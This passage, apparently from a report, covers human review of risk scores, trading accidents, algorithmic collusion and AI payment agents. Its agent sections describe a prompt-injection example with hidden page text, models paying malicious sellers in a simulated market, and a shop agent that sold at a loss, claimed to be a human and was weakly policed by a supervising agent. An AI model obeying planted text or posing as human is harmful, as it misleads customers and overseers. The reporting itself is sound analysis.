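|---|---|
| Only the profile | 0.757 |
| The model's estimate, and after each answer whether the borrower defaulted | 0.779 |
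| The model's estimate | 0.802 |
| Only the profile at first, then the model's estimate and a chance to revise | 0.813 |
| The model without any person | 0.823 |

Of the other two groups, one saw an explanation of the model's estimate and the other found the estimate already filled in as their answer. Neither group did significantly better or worse than people who saw only the estimate.

The gaps are small, and the task was hard. About 26% of the borrowers defaulted, so a participant who ignored every profile and always answered 30% would have scored about 0.806, slightly better than the participants who saw the model's estimate. Participants in every group were unable to reliably tell how accurate they or the model had been, and in two groups the more confident people did worse.

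People did best when they committed to an estimate before seeing the model's. Even their first estimates were better than those of people who never saw the model, apparently because they had learned from its answers to earlier cases. Learning the outcome of each case made people's estimates worse, because many then answered 0% or 100%. A borrower either defaults or repays, so one outcome is poor evidence of whether 30% was a sensible estimate.

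In one test, 1,156 people estimated whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. When a model's estimate was higher than the estimates people made without it, participants gave the model's estimate a weight of about 50% in their answers for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. Asking participants to give their own estimate first shrank this gap by about four fifths. Reviewers can therefore add bias to a model's results by accepting its unfavorable estimates more readily for some people than for others.

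Those participants only had to predict, but officials also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a score may change that decision too. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ran a further online experiment with 2,140 people. Some of them decided on government loans for home improvements, where the lender should weigh the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes. Participants who saw a risk score predicted defaults more accurately, but they were also more cautious at every level of risk and approved 8.3% less aid. If officials behaved the same way, a programme that would have lent $100 million would lend about $92 million, without anyone deciding to make it less generous.

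The participants were members of the public playing a role, so officials who know the work may respond differently. But Green and Chen cite research in which financial professionals showed some of the same biases as other people, sometimes more strongly.

### When the reviewer is worse than the machine

Participants in the 2019 loan test did better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone. This seems to be common. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than a hundred studies, which found that, on average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did worse than the better of the two on tasks that involved making a decision, and on tasks where the AI was better than the people. It did better than either alone on tasks that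 involved creating something, and on tasks where the AI wasn't better than the people.

Arithmetic explains much of this. When a decision is yes or no, each override either corrects a mistake or makes one, so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. The independent team in the earlier table judges 90% of files correctly, while the software judges 95% correctly. Only 450 of the team's 1,400 overrides correct a mistake, and accuracy falls from 95% to 90%.

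The review team makes the agency's decisions less accurate overall, but it cuts the number of families wrongly refused from 500 to 50 and adds 950 wrong approvals. If a wrong refusal does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a wrong approval, families and taxpayers together are better off with the team. That could easily be true of a childcare benefit that indirectly pays the rent, but it probably isn't true of a loan that the borrower can't afford. So the meta-analysis is a strong reason not to expect review to improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that reviewing refusals is useless.

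### Reviewers who noticed

Hotlines in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receive about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), more than the county can investigate. A model uses administrative records to estimate the chance that an investigation would end with the child's removal from home, and call workers see this score when they decide which calls to pursue. These decisions aren't financial, but the workers are in much the same position as a benefits official who sees a fraud score.

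A setup fault sometimes made the tool display the wrong score, which let researchers check whether staff noticed. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers did still use the scores, since decisions had moved closer to the tool's assessments after the county introduced it, according to a later paper on the fault by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova.

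They probably managed this because they had information that the model didn't. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes that they drew on experience and outside information to pursue calls with low scores. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, by contrast, participants read the same seven facts about each borrower that the model had used. They could differ from the model only in how they weighed those facts, and its predictions were more accurate than theirs.

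Reviewers may not be equally alert to every kind of error. If a technical fault distorts one family's score, the score will often clash with the rest of the case. But if a model underrates all parents with irregular earnings, its results may look normal to staff who have seen hundreds like them. Staff may also ignore many scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If so, a wrong score would do the most harm when it was very wrong.

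*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which staff evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's advice. Some could also see which factors had most influenced the algorithm. In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate, and that the gains came from a small number of cases in which staff noticed that its reasons contradicted each other. A hypothetical example is a recommendation to refuse a loan that lists ten years in the same job and no missed payments among the main factors.

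Seeing the factors didn't make staff disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made their disagreements more likely to be right. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, and staff and the algorithm together did better than either alone. Staff who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

This conflicts with Green's view that explanations do not help, and with the experiment in which explanations left lay people no more accurate. Explanations may have helped Wang, Zhang and Lu's evaluators because they did this work for a living or had more information. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang ran another experiment at a large Asian microloan company and found that evaluators decided significantly better when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. These results come from one research group and from lenders willing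 to take part, so they are better evidence that good review is possible than of how common it is.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible result with records from a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's advice when they had collected "soft" information, which doesn't fit easily into a table of figures, such as how well an owner seems to know her customers. They added less when their own interests diverged from the lender's, as the underwriters' interests did in the car loan experiment.

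In investment advice, the worry about harmful overrides may be exaggerated. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank that gave some customers advice from AI alone and others advice from AI and a banker together. They did not find that bankers overrode the AI inefficiently. This finding may not apply to decisions about claims, because a claimant can't ignore a refusal the way a customer can ignore investment advice.

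### Reviewing what a language model wrote

Language models give reviewers more to read because they produce text as well as scores. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check students' tests that OpenAI's o4-mini had graded. The experts had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

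Many of the experts tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades, or to learn where the model was weak and look there for points it had wrongly awarded. The workshops were meant to help design better screens for reviewers, so they did not measure how many wrong grades the experts missed. They do show that checking every answer quickly becomes impractical.

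A language model can also write a fluent reason for almost any refusal. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. In Wang, Zhang and Lu's experiment, the explanations helped because staff could see contradictions between the factors. A well-written paragraph may hide those contradictions, so a reviewer would probably do better with the payslip and the rule the model applied than with the model's explanation.

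### Making review work

These studies suggest that a reviewer needs enough time and either the original documents or a chance to talk to the affected person. She must also be able to overturn the software's result without being punished. Requiring a supervisor's approval does not always prevent overrides, since call workers in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores under that rule. But reporting only disagreements to supervisors teaches staff to agree with the software. An agency could remove that incentive by sending supervisors a random sample of all decisions, including those in which the reviewer accepted the software's answer.

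Giving reviewers feedback is difficult because outcomes often arrive late or never. Even when they arrive quickly, Green and Chen's result suggests that reporting them one at a time can do harm. A monthly summary of the share of a reviewer's overrides that proved right would be less misleading, though none of these experiments tried it.

The best-supported change is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the software's. This costs more. If checking a recommendation takes two minutes, deciding a file afresh takes ten, and reviewers cost $40 an hour, the bill for 10,000 refusals rises from about $13,000 to $67,000. If 5% of those refusals are wrong and the share of mistakes that reviewers catch rises from 30% to 60%, the agency pays about $356 for each extra wrong refusal it catches. By the threshold rule described earlier, that is worth paying for childcare benefit but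 not for a $50 refund.

The rule that lets a machine approve claims but sends every refusal to a person makes it difficult to hide the software's answer from reviewers. If they see only the claims that the software would refuse, they know its answer before they open the file. The agency would have to mix in claims that the software would approve. With 20,000 proposed refusals and 5,000 approvals in the pile, a reviewer who always guessed "refuse" would still match the software 80% of the time. An even mix would hide the answer completely but double the work. The extra files would also serve as the random checks on approvals that the agency needs to detect fraud.

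An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding refusals it knows are wrong to their cases and counting how many they overturn. If they catch 30 of 100, the true rate is probably between about 20% and 40%, which tells the agency roughly what share of wrongly refused families its reviewers miss. Green wants agencies to publish evidence of this kind, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm for important decisions. He opposes using human review to answer doubts about a bad algorithm, because staff may then take the blame for mistakes they had little chance of catching. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing" for advertising a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safer than it is, and an agency that has never tested its reviewers can't know whether it is doing this.

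## Whether AI agents can be trusted to move money

A person needs minutes to review a case properly, which is too slow for share trading. Firms have let software buy and sell shares for decades without a person judging each order, so trading offers the longest record of machines moving money on their own. Two accidents, in 2010 and 2012, show what can go wrong.

### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. To protect its shares against a further fall, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value rises and falls with the S&P 500 share index. According to an edited summary of the official investigation, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the company used a program that aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9%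 of those traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly they sold.

Under a rule like this, the program's own sales can lead it to sell more. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in a minute, so the program sells 900. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, then trade some of these contracts among themselves and raise the volume to 20,000. The program now sells 1,800 a minute, although no new investor wants to hold any. That day, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., while the price fell about 3%. The company completed its sale in 20 minutes, compared with more than five hours for its previous sale of this size.

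The price then dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds, and an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

Pauses, however, caused trouble in the market for individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programmed their systems to stop after a large price move so staff could check what was happening. So many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers, and orders to sell at any price went through for as little as a penny. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but their staff could follow only a few shares because volume had risen almost tenfold.

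Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. level. This reversed sales made for a penny a share, but an investor whose shares sold at half price bore the loss.

Someone at the mutual fund company had decided to sell and chosen the program. Asking that person to approve every small order too would probably have changed little, because each order looked ordinary. A sensible limit on price or speed would have helped much more.

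### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, malfunctioned. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the sequence of events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

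1. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left its code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter that told this function when an order was complete, and did not test the function again.
2. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that used the same switch as the old function. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.
3. On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them.
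4. The market opened at 9:30. The eighth server ran the old function, which kept sending orders because nothing told it that it had already bought or sold enough.
5. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that worked. Those servers then started running the old function too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and having to buy back $3.15 billion of shares it had sold. It lost more than $460 million.

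Senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. If the positions grew at a steady rate, a connected limit would have stopped the orders in about a second.

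Human monitoring failed at Knight because people had to recognise the problem, find its cause and decide to shut down the router while it made over a thousand trades a second. A much slower and cheaper human review would have helped, since the SEC says a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole event.

Knight's owners bore most of the cost. Other investors traded at distorted prices, which helped some and hurt others. The SEC (2013) announced that the company paid a further $12 million to settle the case.

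### Limits on size and speed

Regulators responded to such accidents mainly by restricting how much a program can trade, how fast and at what price.

- Pre-trade limits block an order before it reaches the exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders above preset credit or capital thresholds.
- Circuit breakers stop or restrict trading when prices move too far. In 2012, US regulators approved a mechanism that keeps trades in each share within a band around its recent price. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the width as 5% for shares in the main indices and 10% for most others, with wider bands near the opening and close. If the price keeps pressing against the band, trading can pause for five minutes.
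- Kill switches cancel orders that have not yet gone through. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, says firms must be able to pull any or all of them immediately.

None of these requires a person to approve each trade. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the British text of an EU rule, requires a designated person to authorise each trading algorithm before the firm uses it and after any substantial update. Traders and independent risk staff must watch it in real time. If a strategy executes more than a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a member of staff turns it back on. A person has to approve an individual order only if the limits have blocked it and the firm still wants to send it.

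This reverses the rule proposed for benefits, under which software may approve a claim but only a person may deny one. Under both rules, people make the decisions where a mistake does the most harm. A wrongly blocked trade usually costs a firm a little profit, while a wrongly executed one may cost it hundreds of millions.

The limits work only if firms connect them and regulators check that they have. The US rule on thresholds was already in force when Knight broke it. *Market Access Rule*, part of a 2026 report by FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, still lists firms with unreasonable capital thresholds. The exchanges and other participants who run the price bands say the bands have reduced the harm from sudden price moves, according to a 2026 proposal, published by the SEC, to extend them to overnight trading. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible.

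Mistakes in trading are also easier to recover from and learn from. A trading firm that sets its limits badly usually loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to improve them, and exchanges can cancel the most absurd trades. By default, a family whose software pays a fraudster has neither protection.

### Programs that learn to hold back

Limits on the size and speed of trades cannot stop harm that comes from many small trades that each look reasonable. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) found an example in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, which simulates trading programs that learn by trial and error which orders earn the most. Each program has private information about what an asset is worth.

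An invented example shows what such traders could gain by cooperating. Two of them know that a share trading at $100 is worth $110, and every 1,000 shares they buy in total raises the price both pay by $1.

| | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 each | $106.67 | $11,111 each |
| Both hold back | 2,500 each | $105.00 | $12,500 each |
| Only one holds back | 2,500 and 3,750 | $106.25 | $9,375 and $14,063 |

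Both traders earn more if both hold back, but each could earn even more by buying more while the other holds back. If they trade only once, they will probably compete. If they trade every day, each can punish the other for buying more by trading aggressively afterwards, which may make restraint worthwhile. When both hold back, the people who sell to them get $105 a share instead of $106.67, and the market price is a less accurate guide to what the share is worth.

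Dou and colleagues report that their programs sustained profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. This can happen if the programs learn to punish excessive trading, which they infer from unusual prices. It can also happen if each program stops trying an aggressive trade after losing money on it through bad luck. When all the programs become too cautious in this way, they all earn more.

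In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the finance writer Aaron Brown (2025) rejects the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. That is a fair objection to accusing anyone of a crime, but the people who sold at $105 are as badly off as if the traders had secretly agreed.

A better reason for caution is that the programs colluded in a model market. Yang (2025), in comments on *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, explains that they use a simple method called Q-learning and play the same trading game repeatedly. Real markets have many more participants, and their conditions keep changing. But if programs did collude in a real market, a person approving each order would see nothing wrong, so a regulator would have to look at patterns across firms.

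### Goals given in words

The mutual fund company's program followed a formula, but people give an AI agent its goal in ordinary language, and the agent has to work out what they mean. Someone who tells an agent to "put my spare savings where they earn the most" may find the money locked away for five years when her boiler breaks. The agent did what she asked, and no limit on the size or speed of transactions would have flagged the transfer.

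In a 2025 trial called Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's instructions, which gave it the broad goal to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and message customers.

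An AI agent running a shop for Anthropic's staff lost money. Anthropic says that staff goaded it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Customers could get these sales without technical skill, by asking nicely or persistently, because the agent received its instructions and customers' requests in the same form.

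For a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of the first. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but calls the results mixed. Seymour Cash agreed to requests for lenient treatment of customers far more often than it refused them, a small example of how shared weaknesses limit the use of AI to monitor AI. When the *Wall Street Journal* ran a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025, reporters talked the agent into giving its stock away, leaving it more than $1,000 in debt.

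In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in something an AI agent will read. Suppose an agent is comparing hotels, and one hotel's web page contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for AI agents to book there immediately and ignore the price. A person wouldn't see the text, but a language model would read it with the rest of the page, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish information from commands.

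Microsoft researchers tested whether AI agents can be trusted with payments in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market released in November 2025, where 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. Some models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, sent all their payments to malicious sellers who used prompt injection, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attacks. Most models also accepted the first offer too readily, so sellers gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering better quality. No real money changed hands, and newer models may well do better, but an attacker can try thousands of phrasings and needs only one to work.

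Tests with real money have also produced mixed results. In October 2025 a firm called Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. After about two weeks, four of the six had lost money, and GPT-5 had lost more than 60%. Each model had only one short run, so luck may explain much of the ranking, but the results still give little reason to trust any of them with retirement savings.

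Many agents may also share one model, as the clerks in the earlier example shared a handbook. Suppose a million households use agents built on the same model, and a false rumour about a bank appears online on a Saturday. If every agent moves £3,000 out of the bank, it loses £3 billion in an afternoon, though each transfer is small and each household might have approved it. This has not happened. The nearest real event is the Flash Crash, in which many firms' systems withdrew from the market at the same moment for similar reasons. A market-wide pause stopped the fall, which limits on individual firms could not do.

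### How an agent gets permission to pay

Technology and payment companies have designed schemes that limit what an agent can do with a customer's money.

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which relies on mandates, digital documents signed cryptographically so that any alteration can be detected. If the customer is present, the agent fills a basket and she signs a mandate for those items at that price. If she isn't, she signs her instructions in advance, for example to buy two concert tickets for up to £80 each when sales open. The instructions can also list permitted merchants and set an expiry date. The agent can then buy by itself when it finds something that meets the conditions.

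OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched a different scheme the same month, for purchases inside ChatGPT. The customer confirms each order before it goes through. Instead of the card number, the merchant receives a token that works only for that merchant and only up to a set amount. The card networks Visa and Mastercard also use tokens, let customers set spending limits, and register agents so that shops can tell approved agents from unknown programs.

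Each control deals with some failures and leaves others.

| Control | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate | A seller changing the order or price later; a customer denying that she approved it | An agent misreading a vague instruction that she really did sign |
| Spending cap | One very large loss | Bad purchases below the cap |
| Merchant list | Payments to an unknown fraudster | A listed shop selling the wrong thing or overcharging |
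| Confirmation | Purchases that the customer can see are wrong | Mistakes she can't see, such as a better offer that the agent never showed her |
| Registered agents and tokens | Impostor programs and stolen card numbers | A registered agent that an attacker has tricked |

Signatures protect least against prompt injection. If hidden text leads an agent to buy an overpriced ticket that still meets the customer's conditions, the signatures are all valid and serve as evidence that she authorised the purchase. That may count against her in a dispute, depending on liability law.

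Asking the customer to confirm is the strongest control for a single purchase, but it probably loses its effect fastest with repetition. A customer who has confirmed forty sensible grocery orders will not read the forty-first very carefully, which is an example of automation bias. Confirmation is therefore best saved for unusual payments, such as the first one to a new recipient, in line with the triggers that the Financial Stability Board recommends to firms.

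Where a limit is enforced also matters. Knight had a $2 million limit, but orders did not pass through it. Telling an agent never to spend more than £100 has the same flaw, because a message the agent reads may lead it to break the rule. A cap that the bank enforces still holds even if someone fools the agent.

### Recorded losses

The documented losses so far are small next to Knight's, and many come from cryptocurrency, where transfers are public and usually final. In March 2025, an intruder got into the control panel of aixbt, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency, and made it send out about $106,000. It was an ordinary break-in that a better language model would not have prevented. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde reportedly sent tokens worth about $250,000 on paper to a stranger who had asked for about $300. A technical failure had apparently made it lose track of what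 it owned. The recipient could sell the tokens for only a fraction of their paper value.

In these cases, and in the office shops, the loss fell mainly on people who had set up an agent as an experiment and chosen how much to risk. We know much less about losses to ordinary shoppers. If an agent buys from a fake shop, the bank may well record the loss as card fraud or a disputed purchase, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that such losses are rare. Card companies and banks could measure these losses by marking every payment that an agent starts, which Google's scheme already allows for, and publishing separate fraud and dispute rates for those payments.

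### An agent for the household

The best argument for letting agents handle household money is that many people handle it badly, usually because they lack time. Someone who leaves £10,000 in an account paying 1% when another pays 4% loses £300 a year. An agent could move the savings, pay bills on the day they fall due and notice when an insurance premium doubles. Wealthier people already pay human advisers for this, but few advisers would take on a client with £2,000.

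Much of the work of moving money requires little trust in the agent. If an agent can move money only between a customer's own accounts, an attacker who tricks it gains nothing directly. Paying the customer's usual electricity company about the usual amount is nearly as safe. The danger rises sharply when the agent can pay a new recipient or sign a contract. A bank could hold payments to new recipients for a day and ask the customer before sending them.

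A more persistent worry is that the agent's owner may earn money from the agent's choices. Suppose one savings account pays 4.2%, and another pays 3.9% and gives the agent's owner £40 for every new customer. If the agent picks the second account for the person with £10,000, she earns £30 a year less than she could have. But she also earns £290 more than before, so she is happy and sees no reason to complain. Spending caps, mandates and merchant lists would all allow the transfer, and she would confirm it if asked. When OpenAI launched its scheme, it said that merchants pay a fee on completed purchases. It also said that the fee does not affect which products ChatGPT shows, but customers can't check that for themselves.

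Even an agent with no such conflict may serve some people worse than others. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment published in 2026, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, using real money. People whose agents ran on a stronger model got better prices, and those with the weaker model mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. If better agents cost more, richer households will tend to get better deals.

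I think steering is a good reason to test household agents but a weak reason to forbid them, since price comparison sites and human advisers have the same conflict of interest, and people without an agent lose money through inertia. A regulator could give an agent a thousand savings and insurance tasks where the best offer is known, and record what it chooses. Every agent will make some mistakes, but if they mostly favour companies that pay the agent's owner, the regulator will have found a pattern that no single customer could see.

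## Who answers for a wrong decision, and what the law requires

When a household's agent pays a fraudster, or a benefits program stops the wrong family's money, somebody has to put it right. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A person who has lost a loan or a benefit needs four things from it:

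- a named person or body that answers for the decision
- a reason she can check
- an appeal to someone who can change the result
- a remedy that repairs the loss

One missing item can make the others useless. Suppose a bank's software reads a woman's weekly payslip as a monthly one, and the bank refuses her a loan, telling her that her income is too low. That reason follows from the figure the software used, but she can't contest it unless the bank also tells her the figure.

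### Can automation leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is to blame. We can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee and control. The maker of a machine with fixed rules can foresee what it will do, but a machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so its maker and operator may be unable to predict a harmful action. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

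His argument is stronger on blame than on compensation. In many countries, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if he had no reason to expect it, and an employer must pay for harm caused by a well-trained employee's carelessness. A bank that puts software in charge of loans chose to do so and keeps the profit, so the law can make it pay for the software's mistakes even if it could not have foreseen them.

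The gap doesn't explain the benefit scandals either. Robodebt's software didn't learn from data, and officials ignored warnings about it. Responsibility is more often unclear because people divide the work, with one team designing a system, another buying it and a third signing the letters. In Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders complain that for months nobody could tell who was in charge of the US Department of Government Efficiency, which cut agencies' staff and budgets in 2025. The capabilities of its software did not cause that confusion. Schneier and Sanders want independent inspectors, backed by law, to enforce rules on how agencies use AI.

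Courts have so far generally rejected operators' attempts to blame their software. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before travelling. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a similar principle has been law in California since January 2026. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system there can't defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

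### The reviewer who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite problem, that the blame will fall on someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that the human operator protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Operators and pilots received much of the blame for these accidents, although the design of the systems had contributed.

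An official who has twenty seconds to approve each refusal is in a similar position, because any wrong refusal goes out under her name. The agency's managers set her workload, so they should answer for the errors she misses.

An individual employee doesn't always take the blame for an automated system's mistake. After Knight Capital's trading router ran out of control, the SEC brought its case against the firm, not the technician who had failed to update one of its servers.

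The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, goes further by assigning each senior manager's responsibilities in advance, in a written statement. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, regulators can fine her personally, but they must show that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 the bank TSB mishandled a move to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to supervise the outsourced work properly.

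That case would easily extend to a manager who buys a faulty credit model. But it took five years, and such a fine does not compensate customers. Benefits agencies have no comparable regime, so officials may face hard questions only from a parliament or a public inquiry.

### When the customer's own agent pays

*Moffatt* is about a company's software. If a customer uses her own agent, she may be the one who has to answer for it.

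Hidden text on a web page could trick a shopper's AI agent into sending $600 to a fraudster. American law limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, to $50 if she reports a stolen card or login within two business days. But if she gives her login to somebody else, the bank can generally treat that person's transfers as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. It isn't settled whether the same reasoning applies when she gives it to software. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making bank transfers, up to £85,000. That rule is meant for people who were themselves deceived, and it is less clear what happens if the fraudster deceived only the person's agent.

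The customer could try to recover the money from the agent's maker, but a contract she accepted without reading may limit her claim. Legislators could close this gap by treating a payment as unauthorised if it resulted from an attack on the agent. Banks would then have a reason to enforce caps and check new recipients. They would also need protection from customers who regret a purchase and claim that someone hacked their agent, which is a good reason to keep records of what the agent read before it paid.

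### Article 22 and the credit score

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a general right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Operators that rely on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

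European regulators say a company can't avoid this right by adding a token human gesture to a decision that is otherwise "solely" automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The right is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another uses it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, gave a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it kept the weights secret and argued that only the lender had made a decision.

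In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Without that ruling, neither the lender nor the credit agency SCHUFA would have had to explain the score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would have had no duty to say. The Court didn't define how much reliance counts as "strongly", so a bank that treats a score as one factor among five may still fall outside the rule.

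In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer was entitled to learn which personal data the assessment used and how, in a form an ordinary person can understand. A formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company could explain how different data would have changed the result. For example, a woman with a misread payslip might be told, "with a monthly income of €2,400 instead of €600, we would have approved you", and would see the mistake. If a company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

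These rulings give the refused borrower most of what she needs if she uses them, but Article 22 doesn't require anyone to look for other customers with the same problem.

### A proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. National governments negotiating in the Council of the EU seem to have had similar doubts. The compromise in the Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and its exceptions.

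The note also explains a new recital, a passage that guides how courts read the law. Under a May draft by the Council of the EU (2026), an operator could still rely on the contract exception for a decision made by software even if a human could have made it.

Today, a bank with 200 loan officers would struggle to argue that automated refusals are "necessary", because its officers could read the files. Under the draft, it could automate every refusal as long as a person reviewed the decision when a customer asked. Few people appeal, so most refusals would be final without anyone having judged them. Liberties, a civil rights group, cites the Dutch benefits scandal in its campaign against the package. But the new recital wouldn't change much for a benefits office, which has no contract with claimants and would normally rely on a law that authorises the automation.

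Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks will start only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026) expects in February 2027. Until the two agree, Article 22 stays unchanged.

### What the AI Act covers, and from when

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, setting prices and assessing risk in life and health insurance, and deciding whether people get, keep or must repay public benefits. Suppliers of such systems must control the quality of their data, keep records and design for human oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises Article 14 as requiring that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay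 alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The bank or agency that uses the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that the Act requires a person who can override the system, not just someone present. But regulators can mostly check only paperwork, such as whether an office assigned and trained someone. An office could therefore comply on paper even if its reviewer never disagrees with the system.

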